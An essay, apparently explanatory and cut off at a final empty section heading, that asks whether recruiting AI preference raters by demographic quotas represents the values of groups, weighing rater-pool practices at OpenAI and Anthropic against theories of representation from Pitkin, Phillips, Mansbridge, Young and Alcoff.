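# Does Sampling Raters by Demographic Group Represent the Values of Those Groups?

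## How raters are recruited by demographic group, and what this is meant to achieve

Demographic sampling of raters means choosing the people who judge an AI system's outputs so that together they match some population by age, sex, ethnicity, country or similar traits. A rater is anyone paid or invited to judge AI outputs or other texts; many papers say annotator or labeller. The rater pool for a dataset or training run is all the raters whose judgements go into it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use rater pools because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Advocates of demographic sampling hope that a model trained on a matched pool's judgements will learn the values of the public, and of the groups within it, rather than those of whoever happened to sign up for the work.

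### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but does not make it reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards, partly through preference tuning, which adjusts the model to give the kind of answer raters preferred.

The training data consists of raters' comparisons between answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documentation, reports that raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, saw between four and nine answers to the same request, scored each from 1 to 7 and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair a higher score. The reward model can score answers that no human has seen,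 and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

A more direct method skips the reward model. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) for one comparison as

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) − c ] )

Here x is the request, y⁺ the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ the one the rater rejected, and π the probability the model assigns to each answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and c is a baseline taken from a reference copy of the model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so the make-up of the pool affects the loss only through the choices its members make.

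Early rater pools did not resemble the population of any country. Chalkidis reports that InstructGPT had 40 contractors, 53 percent of them in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States; three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI also screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic's raters of the same year all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were white. Sana and colleagues describe rater pools in general as convenience samples, meaning the people who were easiest to recruit. It is hard to tell whether this has improved, because Chalkidis found no further information on OpenAI's raters from GPT-4 onwards, and only a statement from Google that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data work.

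Developers now use AI feedback alongside human ratings to train models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles during training (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 and writes that it plays a crucial role in training. The company still uses paid workers, whose tasks include preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September.

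OpenAI likewise uses a written document, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training and evaluation. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked answers, and the company used the rankings to propose changes to the Spec. An AI model used the existing Spec to rank the same answers, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. That model had already trained on data related to human preferences, so older ratings probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

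Demographic sampling can be used to choose the people who compare answers or the people who help write the principles. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for written principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

### One recruitment, step by step

The best-documented case of recruiting the public to write principles is *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

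The team defined its population as adults in the United States, partly because several of its members lived there. Other projects define theirs more loosely. OpenAI recruited people from 19 countries who could read English, and a third of the participants lived in the United States. This group was varied but didn't match any particular population. Sana and colleagues set American demographic targets but filled them from everyone in PRISM, a public dataset that links ratings to raters' demographics. Their panel matched American adults on the chosen traits but included people recruited in other countries.

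Huang and colleagues matched participants on age, gender, income and geography. They left out race because PureSpectrum, the survey company that supplied the participants, did not offer it among its tracking tools, so the design did not ensure that Black or Hispanic Americans took part in proportion to their numbers.

A demographic quota fixes how many places go to each category. Sana and colleagues took seven attributes, looked up each category's share of the adult population in census estimates (and, for religion, a national survey), and let the panel deviate from that share by up to a tenth of it either way. In their panel of 145, a category that makes up 12 percent of adults would get between 16 and 19 places. They set these limits for one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of pensioners even if nearly all its pensioners are men.

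Huang and colleagues recruited participants from an online panel, a standing list of people willing to answer surveys. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without that filter had produced poor data. They judged the effect on the sample to be small, noting that 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is less reassuring than they thought, because it means about two fifths of Americans had not heard of the best-known product. Quotas on age and income cannot restore the views of people excluded by the screening question.

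Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The paper reports 1,002 participants, 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, with an average of 34 votes per person, but those totals give an average of 38. Elsewhere the paper sorts 1,094 people into opinion groups, which would make the average just under 35. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve.

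Software then sorted the participants into two clusters, of 708 and 386 people, by how they had voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the estimated share of agreement in one cluster by the share in the other, and kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72. If 95 percent of the larger cluster and 60 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83 percent of all participants support it, but it scores 0.57 and is excluded. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is partly accurate, but multiplying the shares gives a sizeable dissenting cluster something close to a veto. A minority too small or scattered to form a cluster doesn't get this protection.

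These clusters are groups of people with similar opinions. The team used demographics to recruit participants but not to count their votes, and it chose not to break the votes down by demographic group. According to Anthropic's summary (2023), the surviving statements became a constitution of 75 principles, each reworded as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...".

The team trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, keeping everything else the same, including human ratings for helpfulness that the participants did not provide. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. On a test of how closely a model's answers match American political opinion, it scored two to three points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang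 and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, because the public wanted it to be impartial. People may want a chatbot that does not answer as they would, so resemblance to public opinion is an imperfect measure of respect for public values. The experiment also provides little evidence about the quotas themselves, because it compared the public with a company rather than a demographically matched sample of the public with an unmatched one.

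Projects that collect ratings of answers need another way to combine them. Sana and colleagues average the loss within each rater and then across raters, so that a rater with 300 comparisons counts no more than one with 30. Common practice is cruder. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank point out in *Position* (2025) that the major public preference datasets either take one rater's label for each item or merge several raters' labels into one. If the merged label is the majority's choice, a minority's ratings can have no effect on it, even when the minority was carefully recruited.

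### Two claims about a matched pool

The hope that a matched pool represents people's values involves two claims. The population claim is that the pool reproduces the spread of values in the whole population. The group claim is that the raters from a group can represent that group's values.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 belong to a religious minority. Sixty of them want a chatbot to refuse jokes about their scripture, as do 180 of the other 900 adults, for a total of 240, or 24 percent. A developer recruits 50 raters, choosing 5 at random from the minority and 45 at random from the rest. On average, 12 of the 50 will favour refusal, which is also 24 percent, so the population claim is reasonably well supported.

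The claim about groups is harder to defend. If five raters are drawn from a minority group that favors refusal 60 to 40, there is about a 32 percent chance that most of them will oppose it. Even if the sample matches the group's split, with three for refusal and two against, that doesn't settle whether the three may speak for the two. And if the majority view wins, a chatbot trained on ratings from a pool that matches the town exactly will still learn to tell the joke.

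Published projects lean towards claiming to represent a whole population rather than each demographic group within it. Xu and colleagues recommend stratified quotas to get a pool that reflects the diversity of the target population. Huang and colleagues were careful not to suggest that their participants "spoke for" particular demographics, and were wary even of presenting the result as the will of the American public.

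### From group to rating

When they rest on demographic matching, both claims assume that members of a group tend to hold certain values (general standards), that these values shape their attitudes (views on particular matters), and that their attitudes shape their ratings (the scores they give to particular items). Each of these three relationships can be weak.

People of the same age, sex and income can hold different values, as the split minority in the example does. Huang and colleagues concede that participants may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. For example, two residents may both value respect for religion, but only one may think it requires a machine to refuse to tell a joke. Ratings also depend on more than the values an answer expresses. Xu and colleagues note that raters weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently, so a rater may mark down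 a long-winded answer even if they share its moral stance.

Matching a sample on a known trait helps with an unknown one only to the extent that the two are correlated. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) repeats a textbook example of estimating the average length of people's right arms by picking people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths correlate almost perfectly. Several imperfect links in a row weaken the correlation further. If each of the three links from group to rating had a correlation of 0.5, and each stage depended only on the one before it, the correlation between group and rating would be 0.125, and group membership would account for under 2 percent of the variation in ratings. These figures are invented, but correlations multiply this way in general for simple linear relationships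 of this kind.

Group membership can also affect ratings for reasons other than values. Someone who has been the target of a coded insult may recognise it when others miss it. A developer might want that person in the pool for this knowledge, even if their values were average.

### What "representative" means

Some of the confusion between the two claims comes from the word "representative." Chasalow and Levy explain that in statistics, a representative sample has meant a typical case, a miniature that matches the population in its proportions, or a sample that supports accurate inference. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer promoted the miniature in the 1890s. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead of the sample. He held that a sample could be out of proportion and still be sound, provided the researcher knew each person's chance of selection and could weight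 the results. A quota-filled online panel resembles Kiaer's miniature more than Neyman's method, since nobody knows the chance that a given adult would have joined.

In politics, representation also means standing or acting for others. One tradition, descriptive representation, holds that people can do this for a group by being like its members. Rival traditions base it on authorisation, accountability or good judgement. Which traits a developer should match when recruiting raters depends on why it wants likeness. A developer that wants to measure opinion accurately should match traits that correlate with opinion, while one that wants legitimacy should match traits that matter socially or politically, whether or not they predict opinion.

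Chasalow and Levy's history of American crop reporting shows how the two senses can conflict. From the 1860s, volunteers reported on the harvests in their districts, and organisers picked them because they were better judges than their neighbours. In the 1920s the government began asking farmers only about their own farms. The reporters now served as examples of farmers rather than as spokespeople for them, so the exceptional skill that had qualified them became a source of error. A developer that fills demographic quotas and then keeps only the raters who agree with its staff is asking the same people to be both examples of their groups and spokespeople chosen for their judgement.

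## The case in democratic theory for being represented by people like oneself

People have long debated whether resembling others gives a member of parliament the standing to speak for them. Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, recounts that James Madison hoped American voters would choose people wiser than themselves, while opponents of the new federal constitution complained that the resulting assembly would represent only the rich. The opponents lost, but their idea returned in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly through campaigns to elect more women. The theory that grew out of those campaigns is the best available defence of matched rater pools.

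### Standing for people and acting for them

The terms of this debate come from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation, each with its own test. A descriptive representative stands for people by resembling them, and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. A substantive representative acts for people, and is judged by whether those actions serve their interests. A representative can pass either test without passing the other, as when a lawyer serves a client's interests without resembling the client.

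Pitkin also described two formal parts of representation. Authorisation is how someone gains the standing to act for others. Accountability is how those people can make the representative answer for their actions, whether by demanding reasons or by voting them out.

Pitkin's objection to descriptive representation is that resembling the people does not make an assembly authorized by them or accountable to them. Defenders of descriptive representation liked to compare a parliament to a map drawn to scale, an image that goes back to a speech by the French politician Mirabeau in 1789. An assembly that resembles the people gives information about them, as a map does about land, but the resemblance doesn't mean that the people chose the assembly or can dismiss it. On this theory, the assembly has done its job once the information is accurate, and what the rulers then do with that information has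 no bearing on whether the assembly was representative.

This objection weakens the group claim about rater pools more than the population claim. The population claim is that a pool gives information, which it can do without anyone having authorised the raters, just as an opinion poll can. But if "standing for" a religious minority, as in the group claim, means deciding something on its behalf, five raters who share its religion have no more right to do that than any other five.

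The political scientist Henry Farrell uses Pitkin's argument to criticize AI companies in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. His example is OpenAI's call for proposals for a "democratic process" to help set rules for AI. A broadly representative group would discuss the questions and decide on an outcome, but the early experiments would not bind the company. Farrell points out that the public has not delegated anything to such a group, which does not report back and has probably dissolved before anyone outside learns what it decided. The proposed topics, such as how a chatbot should handle disputed views, also had little to do with the company's profits.

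Farrell speculates that mini-publics (small panels drawn partly by lot to resemble a population) are so popular because engineers spend their days compressing large things into small ones that keep the important features, and a mini-public seems to do the same for a country. He suggests that more cynical people in the companies may like the format because it produces only information, which they can ignore when it is inconvenient, but he thinks many of those involved are sincere.

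The criticism applies more to exercises that end in a recommendation than to preference tuning. OpenAI could have read the rankings from its *Collective alignment* project and left its Model Spec unchanged. But when a developer trains a model directly on a set of comparisons, each comparison shifts the model a little, and no executive approves each shift. Raters therefore have an influence that most mini-publics lack. However, the developer still picks the questions and can discard the dataset, and the model's users have no control over the raters who helped shape it.

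### Phillips's argument for presence

Anne Phillips defends representation by people like oneself, though she accepts that likeness does not make representatives accountable. She contrasts a politics of ideas, in which fair representation means that each opinion gets its share of seats, with a politics of presence, in which it also matters who sits in them. In 1861, John Stuart Mill wanted minority opinions represented in parliament in proportion to how many people held them, but took no interest in whether the members came from different occupations or social strata.

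According to the argument for presence, the more freedom representatives have, the more the make-up of the assembly matters. It would hardly matter who cast the votes if party manifestos settled them all in advance. Manifestos don't do this, and most people don't want them to, because they expect politicians to think, deliberate and sometimes lead. Politicians' judgement depends on what they know, which they learn through the lives they have led. If they have all led similar lives, what they have never experienced will skew their decisions.

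Phillips thinks representatives don't always need first-hand experience. A well-informed agricultural expert, for example, could plausibly represent the interests of farmers. Phillips finds it much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent the perspectives of women, because a perspective depends on the position of the person who holds it.

The argument implies that raters' demographic make-up should matter more when their instructions are looser. A rater with a long rulebook, like a politician bound by a manifesto, has little room for personal judgement, while a rater asked only which answer is better has to rely on it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes two developers that took different approaches in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases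 in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. By Phillips's reasoning, the narrowness of Anthropic's pool, which was entirely American and mostly white, was the more serious problem.

Phillips distinguishes representing a group from including its members. New Zealand's Māori seats represent a group, where voters on a separate roll elect their own representatives and can replace them. This makes the representatives accountable to the group but tends to confine them to its affairs. Phillips prefers getting more people from the group into ordinary seats, while acknowledging that nothing obliges these people to speak for their group. Many of the women who entered the British parliament in 1997 had been selected partly because they were women, but they had stood as Labour candidates and had no obvious mandate to resist their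 own government's cut to benefits for single parents.

Demographic quotas for raters are inclusion of this second kind, except that raters are not elected. The theory most sympathetic to quotas therefore supports the claim that they widen the range of experience among raters, but not the claim that those raters represent their groups' values. In a later conversation with Asenbaum, Phillips insists that representation is "representation of others" and may require people to hold back some of their own concerns. A rater who is asked for a personal preference is not trying to represent others.

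### Mansbridge's "contingent yes"

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Jane Mansbridge (1999) argues that who should represent whom depends on the circumstances. Mansbridge first points out that almost all of Pitkin's objection concerns "microcosmic" descriptive representation, in which a whole assembly is a miniature of the population. The far more common "selective" form only raises the numbers of particular groups that some obstacle has kept out. A rater pool matched on every census category attempts microcosmic representation, while a pool that recruits extra members of one neglected minority is an example of the selective form.

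Mansbridge then divides the work of a democratic assembly into aggregation and deliberation. Aggregation settles conflicts of interest by counting, and each interest should have weight in proportion to the number of people who have it. Deliberation works out what is at stake, which requires someone who can speak for each relevant perspective. Left-handed people, for instance, have something to contribute on the design of surgical instruments. A right-handed politician who fears losing left-handed voters will serve them well enough in the vote, but someone who has struggled with the instruments has an advantage in the discussion, because nobody can predict which details will matter.

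In theory, deliberation needs only one left-handed member. Mansbridge gives several reasons why a disadvantaged group usually needs more: its members develop ideas together, a lone member may not dare to voice an unpopular view or may not be believed, and one person cannot sit on all the committees where much of the work happens. The most important reason is that members of a group disagree with one another.

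Likeness can matter for raters even though preference tuning is almost entirely aggregation. Mansbridge can accept a right-handed politician as a representative of left-handers because elections keep that politician attentive to them. Raters face no election, so a right-handed rater has no incentive to favour the answer that suits left-handers and may never think of them. Likeness is therefore one of the few connections between raters and the people their ratings affect, and it is only as strong as the correlation between the trait and the rating.

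A recruiter filling a demographic quota also has less evidence of likeness than voters do. In 1981 Mansbridge asked a rural legislator in Illinois how he knew what his constituents thought of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sex equality in the American constitution. He replied that they had been brought up and had worked the same way he had. The constituents of Carol Moseley-Braun, a Black senator from Illinois, could judge her by her way of speaking and her ties to her church as well as by her colour. The recruiter has only a ticked box on a form, and the company, not the group, chooses the raters.

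Mansbridge identifies four circumstances in which a disadvantaged group benefits from being represented by its own members. When there is mistrust, or when the group has interests that nobody has yet put into words, such representatives improve deliberation. The other two circumstances arise from a history of exclusion. All four apply differently to a rater, who scores answers alone, cannot speak to other raters and is not accountable to a constituency.

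**Mistrust.** Where one group has long dominated another, people communicate more easily with a member of their own group. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that Black Americans were more likely to contact their member of Congress if that member was Black. A parallel study of women found no such difference. In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge complains that scholars still pay too little attention to communication between representatives and the people they serve. Sampling raters by group fails this condition almost completely, because raters and users do not communicate. A Muslim user who dislikes how a chatbot discusses Islam cannot write to the Muslim raters who judged its answers, and would not know who they were.

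In the conversation with Asenbaum, Phillips defends the secret ballot because anonymity protects people who would otherwise face bullying. An anonymous rater can likewise mark down an answer that offends a minority without having to defend the choice. This may make individual ratings more honest, but it doesn't help the rater find out what others in the group think.

**Interests not yet put into words.** When an issue is new, parties have no positions on it and candidates have made no promises about it, so voters may do best to choose someone whose experience resembles theirs and trust that person to react as they would. In 1993 Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, noticed an amendment that would renew a patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. The issue had probably never come up in her election campaign. She argued against the amendment and changed enough senators' minds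 to defeat it.

A single rater can notice an issue that matters to their group. This is the best support for demographic sampling in Mansbridge's theory, because many questions about how a chatbot should behave are new and few people have settled views on them. The rater does not need to know where their reaction comes from. Mansbridge observes in the 2023 essay that a legislator who smokes may be more opposed to cigarette taxes without trying to represent smokers.

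Moseley-Braun was only one of 100 senators, but she won because she could explain to the others what they had missed, and a rater has no way to do that. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, which answer is better depends on a coded insult that only one group recognises. The group makes up 2 percent of the pool, and each comparison goes to one rater chosen at random. About 20 comparisons will reach someone who sees the insult. If the raters of the other 980 see no difference and split evenly, the better answer will win about 510 of the 1,000, a lead so small that chance could easily wipe it out.

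Raters also have no control over the agenda. They judge the pairs of answers they are given, and if both answers share a fault, the comparison cannot record it. Developers could fix some of this. Huang and colleagues let participants write new statements for others to vote on, which at least let one person's observation reach the others. Mansbridge (2023) also values "enclaves" where members of a group think together before facing everyone else, as Black women in Congress did through the Black Maternal Health Caucus. For raters, that would mean bringing people from one community together to discuss difficult answers before scoring them. This would cost more than solitary rating, and the scores would no longer be independent.

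If the law once barred a group from voting, the idea that its members are unfit to rule persists. Seeing members of the group in office weakens that idea, and Mansbridge cares most about how this affects the groups that have power. Because the effect depends on visibility and raters work out of sight, having many raters from a group does little to raise its status.

Exclusion can also leave a group unwilling to accept an institution's decisions as legitimate. Its members may accept them more readily when they see people like themselves taking part. A developer can get some of this benefit by publishing the make-up of its rater pool, but the benefit would be just as large if the ratings had no effect on the model. Mansbridge is writing here about whether people accept decisions as legitimate, which is separate from whether they have good reason to.

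### The costs Mansbridge admits

Mansbridge's yes is contingent because choosing representatives who resemble their constituents has drawbacks. Choosing a national legislature by lot would lose a good deal of skill, but reserving some places for an under-represented group loses almost no skill, as long as the group is under-represented for reasons unrelated to ability to do the job. The greatest drawback of this selective form is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share one nature. Emphasizing subgroups can also weaken loyalty to the whole, and a group that bases its claim on past disadvantage draws attention to that disadvantage. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, Mansbridge (2015) adds that citizens who concentrate on legislators' backgrounds may pay less attention to whether those legislators can and will pass good policies.

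Because of these drawbacks, Mansbridge wanted arrangements that were easy to change. In the 1999 article, she called permanent quotas relatively undesirable and recommended that assemblies designed as miniatures remain advisory and experimental "for a good while". By 2023 she was far more favourable to some kinds of quota outside the United States, after research on the legal gender quotas that many countries impose on parties.

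Mansbridge also warns that voters may stop checking on a representative who looks like them. Raters aren't elected, but a table of their demographics in a model's documentation can similarly reassure readers, who may then not ask how the developer combined the ratings.

Someone also has to decide which groups count. Critics of descriptive representation have long objected that left-handers and redheads could then claim seats too. Mansbridge proposes asking whether a group has fewer representatives than chance would give it, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately kept them out. By these criteria, race belongs near the top of any American list. Huang and colleagues left it out of their recruitment targets because their survey supplier did not offer it, an understandable reason but one unrelated to which groups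 have a claim to be represented.

### Three jobs a rater might have

Politicians know roughly what their job is, but Coyne argues that developers often leave the rater's job undefined. Coyne distinguishes three possible jobs: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, and exercising authority. Each job implies a different standard for successful demographic sampling.

A rater who extends the designers' judgement tries to answer as they would in cases they have no time to consider. The designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, where one of the hiring criteria counted against applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Demographic matching has no purpose in this job, and Coyne notes that one would expect the best imitators to be demographically similar to the designers. The exception is when the designers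 aim to follow the community's standards, because the raters' real job is then to supply evidence of those standards.

Raters can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and the two call for different pools. To check whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, a developer needs knowledgeable raters. To check whether an answer could cause harm, the developer needs a varied pool, because people in different situations may recognise different harms. That pool doesn't have to match census proportions, and how many raters each group supplies is a practical matter. For finding harms, demographic sampling succeeds if adding raters from a group exposes real harms that the pool had been missing.

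Proportions do matter when ratings are used as evidence about a community's views. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people find it offensive for a chatbot to repeat the swear words in a popular song. Sampling has succeeded if the spread of ratings in the pool matches the spread in the community, which is the population claim applied to one question. The developer could check this by giving the same items to a larger and better sample. High agreement among raters is not a sign of quality, because the community may be divided. If 60 percent are offended and 40 percent are not, the developer should report that division instead of reducing it to a single majority label.

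In the most ambitious of the three roles, authority, the raters' judgement counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater could have such authority, but argues that a group could if it were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consented to be bound by it. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". Success would mean that the selection was fair and that the developer left the results in force even when it disliked them. A properly drawn group would keep its authority even if it happened to hold slightly unusual opinions, much as a jury does.

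Most existing pools would fail on both counts, because a quota filled from volunteers on an online panel is not a random draw and developers rarely promise to be bound by raters' decisions. Pitkin's objection also still applies, since the public has not authorised the raters. Coyne concedes that nobody apart from the designers has consented to the raters' authority, but replies that institutions can delegate power, as governments do when they create independent agencies. However, a government can pass on power it received from voters, while a company can delegate only its power over its own product. Raters with this authority could bind the developer without becoming representatives of the public in Pitkin's sense. Even this most ambitious role doesn't support the claim that raters represent their demographic groups, because the authority belongs to the pool as a whole. The few raters from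 a minority share in the pool's decisions but have no special right to decide for that minority.

Coyne recommends separate rating processes for different kinds of question. Designers can settle a chatbot's tone, but Coyne thinks raters with authority should decide whether it takes a stance on who won the 2020 American presidential election or declines to answer, because even a question with a factual answer can raise issues of democratic legitimacy. A single matched pool of raters will therefore suit only some of a developer's tasks.

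Mixing the roles causes its own problems, as when a developer fills quotas and then keeps only the raters who agree with its staff. Coyne also warns of something close to responsibility laundering, in which a company presents its raters as independent judges or representatives but keeps control, so the raters appear to share the blame for harmful outputs.

### Inclusion as a matter of fairness

The arguments so far defend demographic sampling by its results, such as better information or wider acceptance of the model. The strongest reply to sceptics doesn't depend on results. Phillips notes that several arguments for presence have little to do with representation as such. One is that a society fails its citizens if it does not give them all a genuinely equal opportunity to serve as representatives, whatever their sex or race. The Beijing Declaration of 1995 called for women's full participation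 in decision-making "on the basis of equality". *Representation and inclusion* (Phillips, 2012) points out that the idea had by then been gathering force for years, and that Scandinavian parties had been trying voluntary gender quotas since the early 1980s.

Suppose researchers found that age, sex and ethnicity predicted nothing about how people rate a chatbot's answers. A pool of only young white men would then produce the same model as a mixed pool. Many people would still object, just as they would object to a law barring women from juries even if it never changed a verdict. Raters help set the rules for a widely used technology, which gives them a share of power, and nobody should be denied that share because of an irrelevant trait. Unlike the argument that groups should be included because they rate differently, this one gets stronger when traits don't predict ratings, because a developer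 then has no excuse for excluding people over them.

Mansbridge reasons that without obstacles, a group's share of seats would roughly match its share of the population, so a large shortfall suggests an obstacle. For raters, the obstacle might be low pay, the language of the task or distrust of the company. A quota compensates for the obstacle, but removing the obstacle would be better where possible.

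If this is right, fairness gives developers a reason to open up recruitment and to justify each rule about who may take part. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and defended the decision partly by arguing that it had little effect on the sample. That argument addresses accuracy, but those excluded could still complain that they too will have to live with the technology. The developer would need to show that the poor data from earlier pilots justified denying them a say.

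The fairness argument does not show that a matched pool represents anyone's values, because it would hold even if demographic traits predicted no values. It therefore supports neither the population claim nor the group claim. It also does not require exact quotas, because a lottery that gave everyone an equal chance would be fair whatever mix of people it drew. A small group gains little from a place in the pool if the developer keeps only the majority's choice.

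The democratic argument also assumes that rating gives people a share of power. If raters only imitate the designers' judgments, they are doing paid piecework, and fairness requires equal access to the job. A company that hires fairly for such work meets an obligation to the applicants, but it doesn't obtain the consent of the communities they come from.

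## Who speaks for a group whose members disagree

In the hypothetical town, the religious minority split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should refuse jokes about its scripture. Recruiting more raters from the minority would measure the split more precisely, but it would not settle whose answer counts as the minority's. Philosophers and political theorists were debating this problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot, mostly in work on feminism and the politics of race.

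### Speaking for others and speaking for oneself

Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. By then, many feminist writers were cautious enough to say they could speak only for themselves. Alcoff shares their worry, because a speaker's social position affects how listeners take the words, and privileged people have often strengthened their own position by speaking for others. But Alcoff rejects speaking only for oneself as a general rule, because it would leave some people with no one to take up their cause and because it rests on what Alcoff considers an illusion, that a person can speak without affecting anyone else. Alcoff proposes asking in each case why the speaker wants to speak, how the speaker's position bears on the message, to whom the speaker is accountable, and what effects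 the words will have.

The developer stores each choice with the rater's religion and may later describe the pool as representing people of that religion, even though each rater seems to be speaking only for themselves. Raters can explain their motive, which is probably the pay, but only the developer knows what effect their ratings will have.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin thinks an audience can make someone a group's spokesperson just by treating them as one, even if that person doesn't know or doesn't want it. Salkin calls such people conscripted representatives. Salkin would allow this only if the audience has good reason to think the person knows enough to speak for the group, is willing to do so and has the group's authorisation, and if nothing else counts against it. Salkin admits that these conditions are demanding. A rater who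 ticked "Muslim" on a sign-up form has not agreed to speak for Muslims, and no Muslims have authorised the rater to do so.

### The charge of essentialism

Mansbridge counted essentialism as the greatest cost of choosing representatives by group. Applied to raters, the charge runs as follows:

1. A few raters can stand for a group's values because they belong to it only if belonging to the group brings those values with it.
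2. Belonging to a group brings values with it only if nearly all the members hold them.
3. Members of large social groups, such as women, Muslims or Latinos, disagree about many of the questions that raters judge.
4. On those questions, therefore, a few raters cannot stand for the group's values just because they belong to it.

Critics usually add that the mistake does harm. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gives the example of a Latino representative who ends up representing straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian Latinos. Once an audience accepts that person's views as the Latino view, Latinos who disagree are less likely to be heard. Young thinks all representation has this difficulty, because one person always stands for many.

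The most doubtful premise is that a group shapes its members' values only if nearly all of them share those values. Smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it, and growing up in a community could similarly make a view more common without making it universal. In the hypothetical town, members of the minority were three times as likely as everyone else to want the joke refused, so a developer could learn a good deal about a rater's likely answer from their religion. This reply supports using averages taken over many members. It doesn't justify treating any five of them as speaking for the group, or show how to represent the 40 percent who disagree with the majority.

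Another reply is that people can use a category without believing that its members share an essence. Alcoff (1988), in *Cultural Feminism versus Post-Structuralism*, describes "woman" as a concept that feminists cannot define precisely but still need, since their politics starts from women's experience. A developer who recruits 200 women to find out how women disagree assumes nothing about what they have in common. On this view, the developer's method becomes essentialist only when it merges the 200 answers into a single female preference.

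### A shared perspective without a shared opinion

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young replies that members of a group can share a perspective without sharing values. Young distinguishes three things a representative might represent. Interests are whatever affects people's prospects in life, such as money. Opinions are their values, principles and priorities. A perspective is a way of seeing social life that comes from a person's position in it, and it shows in the questions the person asks. People in similar positions tend to notice similar things, even when they draw opposite conclusions.

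This answers the charge of essentialism, but values are opinions under Young's definitions, so Young's defense of group representation gives up the idea that a few members can represent the group's values. Those members can still bring questions and experiences that other people might lack.

Rating is a poor way to collect the observations of a group's members. Suppose two Muslim raters both notice that a chatbot explains Ramadan as if no Muslim could be reading. One marks the answer down, while the other thinks it suits a general audience and marks it up. Their scores cancel out, and the developer doesn't learn what they both noticed unless it asks them.

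Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried something close to this. Thirty raters from the crowdwork site Prolific judged the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretary job and one for luxury skincare. They then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reading, and wrote a short explanation. The researchers later interviewed five of the raters.

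One Black woman tagged her gender on the job advert because she found its mention of a male-dominated executive team slightly misogynistic. On the skincare advert she tagged her ethnicity, because she thought the text treated skin that isn't white as inferior. Another Black woman wrote that the same advert's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. Either woman could fill the same place in a demographic quota. The first woman's change of tag also suggests that attaching one fixed list of traits to everything a rater does will often miss the trait that mattered.

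The tags also did not always match what people wrote. A third Black woman wrote mostly about people on low incomes feeling excluded by the skincare advert, but tagged the passage with her gender. She had also rated the job advert "very fair" before noticing, while explaining her rating, that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who speak English fluently as a second language. An ordinary rating task would have recorded only the "very fair" rating.

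It is hard to tell from this study how much identity affected the ratings. Arzberger and colleagues asked raters to reflect on their ethnicity, gender and ability beforehand, chose texts full of cues about discrimination, and had no comparison group that rated without reflecting. The method is also slow, with sessions averaging 32 minutes for only two texts. Some raters found it upsetting to revisit childhood memories or awkward to admit to privilege, and others wrote almost nothing.

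### Groups within groups

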